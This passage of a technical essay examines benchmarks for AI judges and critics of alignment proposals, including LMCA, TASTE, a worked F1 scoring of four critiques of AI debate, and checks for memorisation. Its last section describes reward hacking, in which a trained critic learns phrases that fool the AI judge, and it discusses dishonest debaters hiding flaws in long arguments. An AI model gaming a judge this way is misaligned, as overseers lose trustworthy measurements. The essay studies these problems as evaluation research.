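Only part of the data is about AI safety. According to an earlier announcement, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, AI safety and decision theory together made up a small minority of the items, though the group planned to increase their share. Books supplied the largest group of positions in the 2025 paper, and many of the topics are in ethics, politics and the philosophy of mind. Most raters also belonged to the same small research group. Their agreement about an argument about freedom is encouraging,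 but researchers with less in common might agree less about an objection to an ELK strategy.

### GPT-5 and the Conceptual Reasoning Index

GPT-5's ratings were closer to the human ratings than any other model's in the 2025 paper. The table shows how far three of the human raters and GPT-5 were from Cooper's first ratings on the same critiques.

| Human rater | Critiques | Human's distance from Cooper | GPT-5's distance from Cooper |
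|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

GPT-5 was a worse judge than a second expert, but not by a huge margin. The human raters' ratings were between a fifth and a third closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were. On the 52-critique test, GPT-5's ratings were 0.169 from the final average, while the human raters' initial ratings were at most 0.127 away.

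Models were better at ranking critiques than at rating how good each one was. When Cooper and colleagues gave models pairs of critiques of the same position and weighted ranking mistakes by how much they mattered, GPT-5 had an error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. Yet only a few frontier models had a smaller mean squared error on the overall rating than a rule that gives every critique the dataset's average, a little over 0.3. The other models may still have understood something about the critiques, since squared error is large when a model gives extreme ratings or expects critiques to be better than they are. But a developer shouldn't treat a model's rating of 0.8 as equivalent to an expert's.

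The current LMCA score doesn't test whether a model's ratings are consistently higher or lower than the experts'. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the score as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Suppose experts rate three objections at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and a model rates them at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The correlation is perfect, but if a scorer accepts every objection rated 0.5 or above, the experts would accept one and the model all three. A scorer who uses a model as the judge should first choose the cut-off by comparing the model's ratings with expert verdicts on objections to alignment proposals.

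Because human ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues estimate that even the best possible judge would score only about 85 out of 100 on LMCA. In August 2026, the leading models were well below that. Based on past trends, the researchers loosely expected models to approach this ceiling about a year later. Beyond the ceiling, the dataset can't show whether a model judges arguments better than the raters do, because a model would lose points for noticing a flaw that all the raters had missed.

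The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines LMCA with two other benchmarks. ACCoRD tests whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't say that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions in which someone can predict what the model will do, or in which it interacts with copies of itself. The formula is:

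index = 0.6 × LMCA + 0.2 × ACCoRD + 0.2 × DTBench

With ceilings of 85, 100 and 100, the highest index score to expect is about 91. On 10 August 2026, Opus 5 led with 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Many different LMCA scores are compatible with that index score. For instance, a model with 95 on DTBench and 60 on ACCoRD would need 71 on LMCA to reach 73.6, but one with 95 on DTBench and 80 on ACCoRD would need only 64. Someone choosing a judge for critiques should look at the LMCA score, since a model can raise its index by getting better at decision theory without getting better at judging arguments.

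### Rating an objection that nobody has rated

LMCA was built to test judges, but its ratings can also help a judge assess new arguments. Suppose experts have rated three objections to the 2018 debate proposal, giving "the judge might be fooled" 0.05 overall, evasive debaters 0.4 and obfuscated arguments 0.9. Another model then writes an objection about ambiguous words. The judge receives the proposal, the rubric and the three objections with their ratings, and rates the new objection on the same scale.

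The examples show the judge how literally the experts read the proposal, what they considered already accounted for, and how damaging an objection had to be to score 0.9. Here, they suggest that the new objection should probably score close to the one about evasive debaters, because both describe a trick that extra rules might stop.

Cooper and colleagues give no figure for how accurate such ratings are. A scorer could test a judge by hiding the rating of one expert-rated objection and asking the judge to predict it from the others. The scorer could also remove the most similar example and see whether the prediction changes. If it changes a lot, the judge may be copying that example's rating. Passing both tests would still be little evidence that the judge can rate objections unlike any the experts have rated, which are the ones for which a scorer most needs a good judge.

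### Weak critiques that models rate highly

One LMCA position claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely descriptive facts. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critic wrongly objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". That premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral claim is hidden in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Three human raters gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and praised its precision. The human raters gave between 0.95 and 1 to another critique, which found the moral claim in the second premise.

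The critic identified the right kind of flaw but in the wrong place, and the model judge didn't check the location. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the judge reaches a verdict without much thought. An objection to debate could mislead a judge in the same way if it used the vocabulary of obfuscated arguments but placed the flaw in a step that works.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to eliminate such mistakes through training. The researchers used expert ratings from LMCA to train Qwen 3.6-27B, a much smaller model than the leading ones. The model rates a critique with one digit from 0 to 9, without reasoning first, and the researchers average the digits, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. If the model assigns half the probability to 6 and half to 8, the rating is 7. Training moved the probabilities towards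 a bell curve around the expert's rating, so that the penalty was smaller for a near miss than for a large error.

The table covers critiques in one test set that the expert rated 0.1 or below. The model hadn't seen any of them in training.

| Weak critiques | Number | Untrained model's average rating | Untrained model gave 0.9 or more | Trained model gave 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
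| Written by people | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained model was a poor judge of both groups, but it gave very high ratings to weak model-written critiques almost three times as often (29% against 10%). It may have overrated fluent, confident prose, though the researchers also point to how the critiques were selected. When Cooper and colleagues built LMCA, they had models write many critiques and used their best model judges to choose among them. They kept some on which the judges disagreed and some that the judges rated highly, including a few that didn't deserve it. Some of the weak model-written critiques in LMCA are therefore ones that a model judge had already overrated. The researchers think this selection effect was fairly weak, and nobody chose the critiques to fool Qwen in particular, but the gap still doesn't reliably measure how much the model favours machine-written prose.

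A judge could also improve on this dataset by learning to recognise a model's style and mark it down, because model-written critiques in LMCA are weak more often than human ones. Such a judge would be useless for comparing AI critics, because models would have written everything it read. The researchers therefore had the critiques reworded, and the trained judge kept its advantage over the untrained one. This makes it unlikely that the judge had memorised wording, but rewording may leave other clues, such as the order of the points or an overconfident conclusion. A better test would have the judge compare weak and strong critiques that the same model wrote about the same proposal.

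Training improved the model's ranking of critiques on all five train-test splits and closed about half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8. Longer training helped further in the one split where the researchers tried it. The ranking error there fell from 0.111 to 0.076 with the standard amount of training, and to 0.053 with four times as many passes through the data. A few hundred rated critiques were enough for these gains, which should interest anyone who wants a judge for alignment proposals but can get only a few weeks of experts' time. The researchers haven't yet trained a critic against the judge. They expect reward hacking to be a major problem when someone does, because a critic has many opportunities to find arguments that the judge overrates.

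### What agreement leaves out

LMCA is about how good an argument is. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers the broader question of which of two research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 135 proposals, each for an experiment, in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them scored the three proposals alone, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores.

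Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the pair who hadn't taken part in that discussion. This check, which the LMCA meetings lacked, gave much less encouraging results. Researchers agreed with the other pair 53% of the time before the discussions, which is close to chance, and 49% afterwards. Agreement seemed to improve only for judgements made with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. Discussion may therefore make two people agree more with each other but not with anyone else, and this may account for some of the convergence in the LMCA meetings. But choosing between two proposals also requires a view on what is important and what will work, so it is more like judging a conclusion than judging an argument. Cooper and colleagues' premise would predict roughly this low level of agreement.

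To get a usable benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most of the other models did no better than chance. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points.

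Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it was apparently right on only about a quarter of the other 18. Models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they and the researchers were told not to focus on that. A judge of critiques might similarly ignore an instruction to disregard length. Seeing examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggest that they often looked for simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A judge shown rated objections to a proposal could do the same.

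The comparison between models and researchers in *TASTE* isn't entirely fair. A reader pointed out in the comments that the researchers had discussed their answers and the models hadn't. The benchmark's team agreed that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader doubted that the researchers had given a considered opinion, since they spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion.

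The filters raise agreement by discarding most of the researchers' preferences. Only 65 of the 353 preferences that Baig and colleagues compared after discussion came with strong confidence. Whether this is a loss depends on why the researchers disagreed, which Baig and colleagues studied by classifying transcripts of the discussions.

| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
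| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposals had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

A benchmark loses nothing useful by excluding disagreements that came from misreading, but at least 44% of the disagreements came from different expectations or priorities. In alignment those are often the ones that matter, as in Yudkowsky's dispute with Christiano over amplification. If a benchmark leaves out every case of this kind, a high score shows that a judge can recognise clear successes and failures, but not that it can assess the disputes researchers would most like help with. The filters also favour familiar topics, because people are more confident about what they know.

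Scorers can keep contested cases separate, as with disputed entries on a reference list, and record each expert's verdict and reasons. If one expert misread the proposal, the others can correct the mistake and move the case to the main set. Otherwise, the split is useful for testing a judge. Suppose four experts are divided two to two on an objection, and a model gives it a 95% chance of being valid. The model may have found something two experts missed, or it may just be overconfident. The scorer can show the model's reasons to the two who rejected the objection and see whether either changes their mind.

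## Four critiques of one proposal, scored under different rules

A panel of experts lists five weaknesses in the 2018 version of debate, and four models each write a critique of it. The panel, critiques, weights and scores in this example are invented, but the weaknesses are real. Barnes and Christiano described the first in 2020. The other four come from the original paper, in which Irving and colleagues list their own reasons to worry about debate. The models get the paper without that part, so they can't copy it.

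| Weakness | What goes wrong | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated arguments | Neither debater can find the false step in a long argument | 3 |
| Belief bias | The honest debater's reply depends on premises the judge doesn't accept | 2 |
| Combining evidence | A debate follows one line of evidence, but the answer depends on weighing several | 2 |
| Unstable training | Debaters that have become honest forget how to expose lies, so lying pays again | 1 |
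| Lost performance | Debating takes more capacity than just knowing the answer, so developers prefer systems that don't debate | 1 |

The weights add up to 9. Obfuscated arguments get the most weight because the problem was still open years later. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes how to avoid it as an area of active research. Irving and colleagues already suggest partial remedies for some of the other weaknesses, such as a majority vote of several judges for belief bias and a pool of earlier opponents for unstable training.

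### The critiques

Critique A makes two objections, both on the list: "A dishonest debater can spread a false claim over hundreds of steps, so that nobody, including the debater, knows which step is wrong. If the judge already believes the false answer, the honest debater may have to argue from premises the judge rejects."

Critique B contains twenty objections. They include both of A's and two more from the list, "One exchange can't settle a question that depends on many separate pieces of evidence" and "Debaters that never meet a lie may forget how to expose one." The other sixteen are wrong. For example, one is that debate trains an agent to deceive by assigning it the false answer. In the paper, both agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one.

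Critique C makes three objections. The first is about obfuscated arguments. The second is valid but isn't on the list: "At best, debate keeps the share of wrong answers small, which isn't enough if a single wrong answer could cause a disaster." The third is that a debater can win by making more arguments than his opponent has time to answer. This is wrong because the paper's rules require the opponent to refute only one of them.

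Critique D makes five generic objections: "Human judges can be biased. Complex questions involve many kinds of evidence. The method may not scale. The experiments need stronger baselines. Real-world use will raise further challenges." A lenient judge matches the first to belief bias and the second to combining evidence.

Critiques like B and D are common in AI peer review. *PRAIB* (2026) found that models often list more weaknesses than human reviewers do and often pack several into one bullet point. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) grouped the weaknesses in reviews into 14 themes and found that complaints about weak comparison with baselines were especially common in the models' reviews. Lenient matching is common too. In *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (2025), GPT-4o rated how closely two criticisms were related as none,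 weak, medium or high, and "medium" or higher counted as a match.

C's unlisted objection resembles a condition in a later paper by some debate researchers. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. The argument only limits how often the system makes mistakes, so it also has to show that a few mistakes can't do much harm. The paper's example is an AI research agent in an offline data centre, which works for perhaps 12 hours, sends back something like a research paper and is then reset. Debate alone wouldn't justify using the same agent where its first serious mistake could be irreversible.

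### From recall to F1

At first, the scorer counts every unlisted objection as wrong and accepts D's loose matches.

| Critique | Weighted recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5/9 = 56% | 2/2 = 100% | 71% |
| B | 8/9 = 89% | 4/20 = 20% | 33% |
| C | 3/9 = 33% | 1/3 = 33% | 33% |
| D | 4/9 = 44% | 2/5 = 40% | 42% |

B has the highest recall because it finds every weakness A finds and two more. It has the lowest F1, slightly below C (32.7% against 33.3%), because sixteen of its twenty objections are wrong. With a precision of 20%, B's F1 would be only 33% even if it had found every listed weakness. B can therefore beat A on F1 only if A's recall falls below 20%, however the panel sets the weights.

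Whether B deserves this depends on what the developer wants. B would score higher under the rule Cooper and colleagues use, which multiplies centrality by strength. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports only recall, because experts would have to judge any comment that matches no planted error. It treats high recall as necessary but not sufficient for a good reviewer.

Recall and F1 also rank reviewers differently in published results, though the gaps are usually smaller. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) compared reviews a model wrote in the same session that produced the work with reviews it wrote in a fresh session. Same-session reviews reported more findings (5.6 against 4.5 per piece of work) and had slightly higher recall (28.3% against 27.1%), but lower precision (26.2% against 31.5%) and lower F1 (27.1% against 28.6%). Both kinds of review found an average of 1.4 real errors,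 so the extra findings were nearly all false positives.

D's second place on F1 is harder to defend than B's last place. D ranks above C because a loose match counts as much as an exact one and C's best objection counts as an error.

### Correcting the list and the matches

The scorer now asks experts to judge C's unlisted objection, and they find it valid. If it counts only towards precision, C's precision rises to 67% and its F1 to 44%, just ahead of D. If the panel also adds the weakness to the list with a weight of 3, the total weight rises to 12. C has recovered 6 of the 12, which raises its F1 to 57%.

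A's score drops from 71% to 59%, although the critique itself is unchanged, because the list now includes a serious weakness that A missed. The original score was too high because it measured A only against weaknesses the panel knew about. B and D drop to 31% and 36% for the same reason.

Next, the scorer runs a swap test. The judge accepts D's remarks about bias and evidence as matches for amplification too, which suggests that the matching is too loose. The judge rereads the remarks, finds no explanation in either of why debate would fail, and withdraws both matches. The objection about obfuscated arguments also matches an entry for amplification, but it keeps its credit because it includes the mechanism.

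| Critique | Original F1 | After adding C's weakness | After also withdrawing D's matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71% | 59% | 59% |
| B | 33% | 31% | 31% |
| C | 33% | 57% | 57% |
| D | 42% | 36% | 0% |

The text of the four critiques stays the same, but C moves from third place to second once the scoring rules count its discovery, and D falls to last once they require reasons.

### Changing one choice at a time

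Each row of the table starts from the corrected scores and varies one scoring choice to show whether the order of the critiques changes.

| Change | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 31% | 57% | 0% |
| The new weakness has a weight of 1 | 67% | 32% | 50% | 0% |
| All six weaknesses count the same | 50% | 31% | 44% | 0% |
| Obfuscated arguments become three entries with a weight of 1 each | 40% | 29% | 44% | 0% |
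| Obfuscated arguments become three entries with a weight of 3 each | 43% | 28% | 44% | 0% |
| Experts wrongly reject C's valid objection | 71% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Experts wrongly accept C's invalid objection and list it with a weight of 1 | 56% | 30% | 70% | 0% |

A beats B in every row. C also beats B, but by less than one percentage point if experts reject its discovery. D stays last unless the scorer accepts its loose matches again, which would put it ahead of B. The order of A and C is much less certain.

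Experts might disagree about how much weight C's discovery deserves. One might give it 3 because it rules out using debate alone where the stakes are highest. Another might give it 1 because Irving and colleagues already expected developers to need other methods alongside debate. A leads C by 17 points at a weight of 1 and by 2 points at a weight of 3, the top of the scale. C would overtake A only at a weight above about 3.3.

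Splitting the heaviest entry, obfuscated arguments, into three puts C ahead of A. A and C each make the point once, so each gets credit for one of the three new entries. This hurts A more because obfuscated arguments made up three fifths of the weight it had recovered, compared with half of C's. A careful panel would keep a single entry, but a less careful compiler could easily split it and reverse the ranking.

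In other kinds of scoring, overlapping entries can instead give credit for the same thing several times. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), an answer that explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours scores lower than a less informative answer, because the latter's single recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria. Allowing only one credit per objection prevents this, unless a critic states each condition as a separate objection.

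The verdicts on C's objections make the largest difference. If experts reject the valid one, C's score falls to 33%, and if they accept the invalid one, it rises to 70%. Accepting the invalid objection is an easy mistake to make. Irving and colleagues admit that a judge may still believe a debater's convincing point after the same debater's weaker point has been refuted. An adjudicator who remembers that remark might accept C's claim about too many arguments, even though C said nothing about judges ignoring the rule.

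Such mistakes can be common even when the answer should be clear. Ebadian and colleagues estimate, from a human check of a sample of the planted flaws in *Tampered ML*, that only 86% of the items are valid (95% confidence interval 81% to 91%). They also found that models tend to favour flawed designs that look more specific, transparent or conventional, so a model adjudicator might score C's specific but mistaken objection too generously. If adjudicators got one verdict in seven wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in C's two verdicts would be about one in four.

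At that rate, about two of B's sixteen rejected objections would also be valid. If both were added to the list with a weight of 1, B's F1 would rise to 42%, still well below A's 53% and C's 52%.

In this example, changing the weights matters less than changing the entries or the verdicts. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) found something similar when it kept a set of scoring criteria fixed and tried two ways of combining the results. Neither improved the scores consistently, and the paper concluded that the design of the criteria matters more. Rankings on two published benchmarks were also fairly stable under different weights. *ReFigBench* (2026), which scores AI reconstructions of scientific figures, tried twelve sets of weights, and the rank correlation with the original order never fell below 0.95. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) tried four alternative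 weightings, and its three agents kept the same order each time.

Those benchmarks average over many tasks, so a single verdict can't move a score by 24 points as it does for C. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) shows how a small sample can make a ranking look more sensitive than it is. One of its measures depended on a category with only two examples, and another barely separated the models. Without those two measures, the apparent disagreement between rankings fell by about a third. Testing the four models on twenty proposals would reduce the effect of chance mistakes, but it wouldn't help if the compiler had split the heaviest entry on every list, because the same bias would affect all twenty.

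### What to report beside the score

There is no standard format for reporting such a result. NIST, the US standards institute, wrote in a 2026 request for comments on its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for AI evaluation are "only beginning to emerge". The table below shows what a scorer could publish with an F1, using critique C as the example.

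| What to report | Critique C |
|---|---|
| Version of the proposal and date of the list | The 2018 paper, with the list as it stood after one addition |
| Weighted recall and precision | 50% and 67% |
| Number of objections | Three: one on the original list, one valid and added, one invalid |
| Serious weaknesses found (weight 3) | Two of two |
| F1 with equal weights | 44% |
| Range of F1 in the checks above | 33% to 70% |
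| Matching rule | The objection must state the mechanism |
| Adjudication | Who judged the unlisted objections, and how often they disagreed |

Unlike F1, the line about serious weaknesses shows that only C found both weaknesses with a weight of 3. A and B each found one, and D found neither. A critique that found everything except obfuscated arguments would still have a weighted recall of 75%. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, therefore reports recall separately for critical and minor flaws and scores whether a reviewer puts the most severe criticisms first.

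Scores under equal weights are worth reporting because experts' weights aren't always an improvement. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) compared equal weights with a benchmark's official ones in ten settings, and the official weights did worse in four and made no difference in two. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) treats weights as testable claims, for example by asking a panel which criteria are essential and checking whether those have the largest weights. Using several experts should help. Dang and Lin's *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions*, a study of the 2006 TREC question-answering evaluation, found that combining several assessors' views of importance made the scores more stable and took only a little extra work.

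If a model critiques several proposals, the scorer must also say how the results were combined. Suppose one model wrote A about debate and a critique like B about amplification. The average of its two precision scores is 60%, but if the scorer pools the objections, only 6 of 22 earn credit, or 27%. The average gives both proposals equal weight, while the pooled figure mostly reflects the longer critique. The scorer also needs a rule for critiques that earn no credit or make no objections. D's recall and precision are both zero, so its F1 is undefined unless the scorer sets it to zero. Precision is undefined for a critique with no objections, and *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) skips such cases. Skipping them can inflate the score of a model that makes no objections to difficult papers, unless the scorer also reports how often this happened.

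A result based on several proposals should include a confidence interval. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) recommends stating how the interval was calculated and which unit was resampled. For critiques, that unit should be the proposal, because objections to the same proposal are scored against the same list of weaknesses, often by the same judge. Treating twenty such objections as independent would make the interval too narrow. Resampling proposals doesn't cover disagreement between judges, but a second judge could score the same critiques to show how much the result depends on the first. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) calls for evaluators to report which sources of uncertainty they included and which they left out. With enough models and proposals, a statistical model like the one NIST tested on 22 language models could estimate how difficult each proposal is, which would show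 whether a low score came from a weak critic or a hard proposal.

Publishing the critiques with every match, verdict and weight is even more useful. A reader who thinks that C's discovery deserves a weight of 1, or that D's first remark should have counted, can then recalculate the scores without anyone judging the critiques again.

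## Whether the score measures research ability or memory

Publishing every critique, match and verdict lets readers check a score, but it also puts the answer key on the web, where developers collect training data. Researchers have already discussed the weaknesses of famous proposals such as debate, amplification and ELK online for years, and most large models have probably trained on those discussions. A model that explains obfuscated arguments when given the 2018 debate paper may have worked the problem out, or it may be repeating what Barnes and Christiano wrote in 2020.

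A critic that recalls known problems is still useful, since a team designing a new version of debate could use it to catch one that others found years ago. But a high score on debate is weak evidence that the critic would find weaknesses in a proposal nobody has criticised yet.

Developers can't solve this by removing a few documents from the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases, translations and later discussions of a test item as contamination, along with exact copies. People explain obfuscated arguments in papers, podcasts and forum replies, so a model could learn how they work without training on the original post. Contamination is also hard to detect after training. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method consistently reliable across types of contamination,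 levels of access to the model and stages of training. A scorer therefore has to look for signs of memorization in the critiques themselves.

### Checking for memory

The quickest check is to give the model only the proposal's title and date, ask for the proposal's weaknesses, and score the answer against the usual list. Suppose a model recovers 60% of the list when given the debate paper and 45% when given only its title and date. A title contains almost nothing about mechanisms, so most of that 45% must come from memory. The other 15 points may come from reading, but the text could also have helped the model recall objections that the title alone did not bring up, so the check gives only a lower bound on memory's contribution.

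A second check is to test models on papers submitted after their training data ended. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,099 research plans from machine-learning papers submitted to the ICLR conference between 2022 and 2026, left out the results, and asked 12 models whether each plan was sound. On average, the models approved 74% of the plans whose methods the conference's reviewers had rated poorly. Models whose training data ended before the 2026 submissions approved 77% of the poorly rated plans from that year, close to their 74% across all years. Familiarity with the papers therefore doesn't explain why models approve so many poorly rated plans. But the approval rate ranged from 67% to 80% between years, so the comparison could easily have missed a small effect of memory. Most of these papers are also obscure, and a model is much more likely to remember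 criticisms of debate.

Date splits also become less reliable as newer models are trained. *RPC-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models understand research papers, reserved papers from 2024 for its final test, and a model trained in 2026 may well have seen them. It also reworded questions taken from peer reviews so that a model couldn't simply recall the original wording. *RPC-Bench* argues that partial exposure to a paper isn't the same as understanding it, and that memory isn't the main cause of high scores, because newer models would then do steadily better, and they didn't. These arguments are reasonable for questions that require combining evidence from a long document, but less reassuring for a critique of debate, where a model can earn full credit by remembering one paragraph of a forum post.

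For an old proposal, the scorer can compare weaknesses by date instead. Later ones may be harder to find, since experts took longer to notice them, so the comparison needs two models with different training cutoffs. The results might look like this:

| Model | Recall of weaknesses published before both cutoffs | Recall of weaknesses published between the cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 60% | 20% |
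| Newer | 65% | 50% |

The newer model scores 5 points higher than the older one on weaknesses that both models could have seen, and 30 points higher on those that only the newer model could have seen. Memory probably accounts for much of the extra 25 points, although the newer model may also have improved most at finding difficult weaknesses.

A scorer can also disguise the proposal. Ho and colleagues removed method names and other identifying phrases from their plans, and the models' verdicts changed by only about one percentage point. Debate is harder to disguise. An editor could turn the two AI agents into consultants advising a hospital board, but a model may still recognise the structure, and hiding the structure would change the proposal. The scorer should ask the model afterwards which published proposal the text resembles. If the model answers "AI safety via debate", an unchanged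 score is not evidence of whether it relied on memory.

The last check uses the same kind of edit as the repair test, which changes a proposal so that a known objection no longer applies. For example, the editor could limit debates to ten steps and have the judge verify every one, so that the judge would catch any false step. A model that still objects to obfuscated arguments hasn't taken the new rule into account. It may be repeating an objection it remembers, or it may have read carelessly. Disguising the edited proposal helps to tell which, because a remembered objection is more likely than a careless one to disappear when the model no longer recognises the proposal as debate.

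Memory can also lower a score. In one of Ebadian and colleagues' comparisons of experiment designs, a model claimed to remember the original paper, got it wrong, and picked the flawed design because it matched the false memory.

### Proposals that no model has seen

Using unpublished research prevents the problem. Redwood Research suggests testing whether AI systems can reproduce or improve on unpublished findings from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which both do conceptual work on AI risk. For critiques, the most useful documents would be internal memos that propose an idea, together with the comments that led colleagues to abandon it.

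The research already exists, but somebody at each organisation has to find the documents, remove anything sensitive and agree to show the rest to a model that another company may run. People leave work unpublished because it failed, they never finished it or they consider it risky to share, and any of these reasons could make its flaws easier or harder to find than those of a published proposal. A memo written for six colleagues may also leave out assumptions they all share, and a critic could lose credit for objecting to something the group had settled in conversation.

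Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing a model on research that people completed after its training cutoff. They note that more such research is available for weaker models with earlier cutoffs, but a result for a weak model may not hold for a strong one. Redwood Research also considers controlling what a model learns, for instance by training one from scratch on data from before some early date. Even the 2018 debate paper would then be new to the model, but the test would require training a whole model.

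New proposals are probably the best source of test cases. Before releasing a proposal, its designers could send the draft to five experts, who each list its main weaknesses without seeing the others' lists. The models critique the same draft, and the scorer keeps everything private until the scoring is done. The scorer also has to keep the dated draft, because the designers will fix some of the flaws before they publish. If each expert spends three hours on a draft, twenty proposals take 300 hours of work from people with little time to spare.

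New proposals can still be familiar, though. Most new schemes for overseeing AI borrow from older ones, so a critic could take a known objection to AI debate and apply it to a new variant with little thought. Baig and colleagues addressed the shortage of new proposals by having Claude Opus 4.6 write them. This makes proposals easy to produce, but judging them still takes experts' work. Proposals written by one model may also share faults that related models overlook.

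According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people quickly copy new benchmarks into other datasets and discussions, and even restricted ones can leak, for example when developers train one model on another's outputs. Cooper and colleagues share LMCA only on request. Ebadian and colleagues released part of their benchmark publicly, in files containing a marker string that helps detect whether a model has trained on them, and offer the rest on request. These measures slow leaks, but a scorer should still plan to replace some proposals every year.

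### Proposals with a planted flaw

Planting a flaw takes much less work than collecting new proposals. An editor could change prover-estimator debate so that Alice sees Bob's next estimates before she says whether his last ones were too high or too low. She would then earn rewards from random variation in his estimates, even if her argument was worthless. Nobody has criticised this version, and the scorer knows at least one of its flaws. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* planted errors in 74 papers because real papers come with no record of which comments on them are correct.

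Dycke and Gurevych needed only about two minutes of a model's time to edit a flaw into each paper, and human annotators judged that 88% of the changes to the papers' reasoning had worked as intended. People still have to check each flaw, and they confirm fewer of the hard ones. Ebadian and colleagues had graduate-level reviewers check 79 planted flaws that their three strongest models had all failed on. The reviewers confirmed only 52 of these (66%), compared with 82 (93%) of the 88 flaws that at least two of those models had handled correctly. As models improve, a benchmark relies more on the items they still get wrong, so bad items make up a growing share of their apparent mistakes.

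When reviewers rejected a planted flaw, they usually agreed that the edit had changed the experiment but didn't think the change made it clearly worse. Some saw the change as a legitimate alternative or a trade-off. Such disputes are probably more common for alignment proposals, where nobody can run both versions and compare the results.

A planted flaw can also be easier to notice than a natural one. People who read 50 of the contradictions inserted by Teo and colleagues rated 34% as fitting poorly with the neighbouring sentences. A critic could learn to look for these poor fits. If it remembers the original or can find it online, it can also spot the edit by comparing the two versions, although it would still have to explain why the edit matters. Difficulty also depends on who plants the flaw. In *FLAWS* (2025), models generally found errors inserted by GPT-5 harder to identify than those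 inserted by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best model at the time identified no more than 39.1% of all the errors, even with ten guesses per paper.

Ho and colleagues' results show that obvious planted flaws can make a reviewer seem stricter than it is. They took 100 plans with good ratings and replaced the datasets and measurements with ones from an unrelated field. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%, but the model approved 35% of the plans that human reviewers had rated poorly. Planted flaws are best for comparing critics on a known type of mistake, and a scorer should report those results separately from results on natural weaknesses.

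### Training a model on the score

Once a developer trains a critic on the score, the score's flaws affect the critic as well as the measurement. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats misleading benchmarks and exploited training rewards as the same problem, in which a proxy becomes a worse measure of its target as people optimise for the proxy.

A model trained to match reference lists could learn their style, as well as learning to repeat what the field already says. If every entry names a failing step, a mechanism and a consequence, the model can write all its objections that way, and even a bad objection will look like a reference entry.

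The judge's mistakes are harder to control for, because training can make them more common. Suppose that before training, the judge wrongly accepts 3% of non-matching objections, but 30% of the few that end with "and neither side can detect this". A model rewarded for false matches will start to use the phrase in most of its objections, and the judge's true error rate will climb towards 30%. Correcting the scores with the 3% measured before training would then make the model look much better than it is, so the scorer has to measure the judge's error rates again on critiques from the trained model.

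Some developers already use AI judges to train models in this area. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* uses a prompt in which Claude Opus 4.5, the judge, is told that it is helping to train a model that turns short alignment proposals into 1,000-word plans for a first experiment. A plan could earn a high score by matching Opus 4.5's preferences, whether or not the experiment would be informative.

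Held-out lists are a partial check against memorisation. In its August 2026 study of automated alignment research, Anthropic gave each problem three sets of benchmarks: one to improve against, one held out, and one to measure general capability. A developer could similarly train a critic on lists for twenty proposals, test it on ten others, and check that it hasn't become worse at unrelated work. The held-out proposals should come from different families, because a critic trained on one variant of debate can reuse memorised objections on another. Different experts should write the held-out lists. The developer also shouldn't keep using held-out results to choose between training methods, because the held-out lists would gradually become part of the training.

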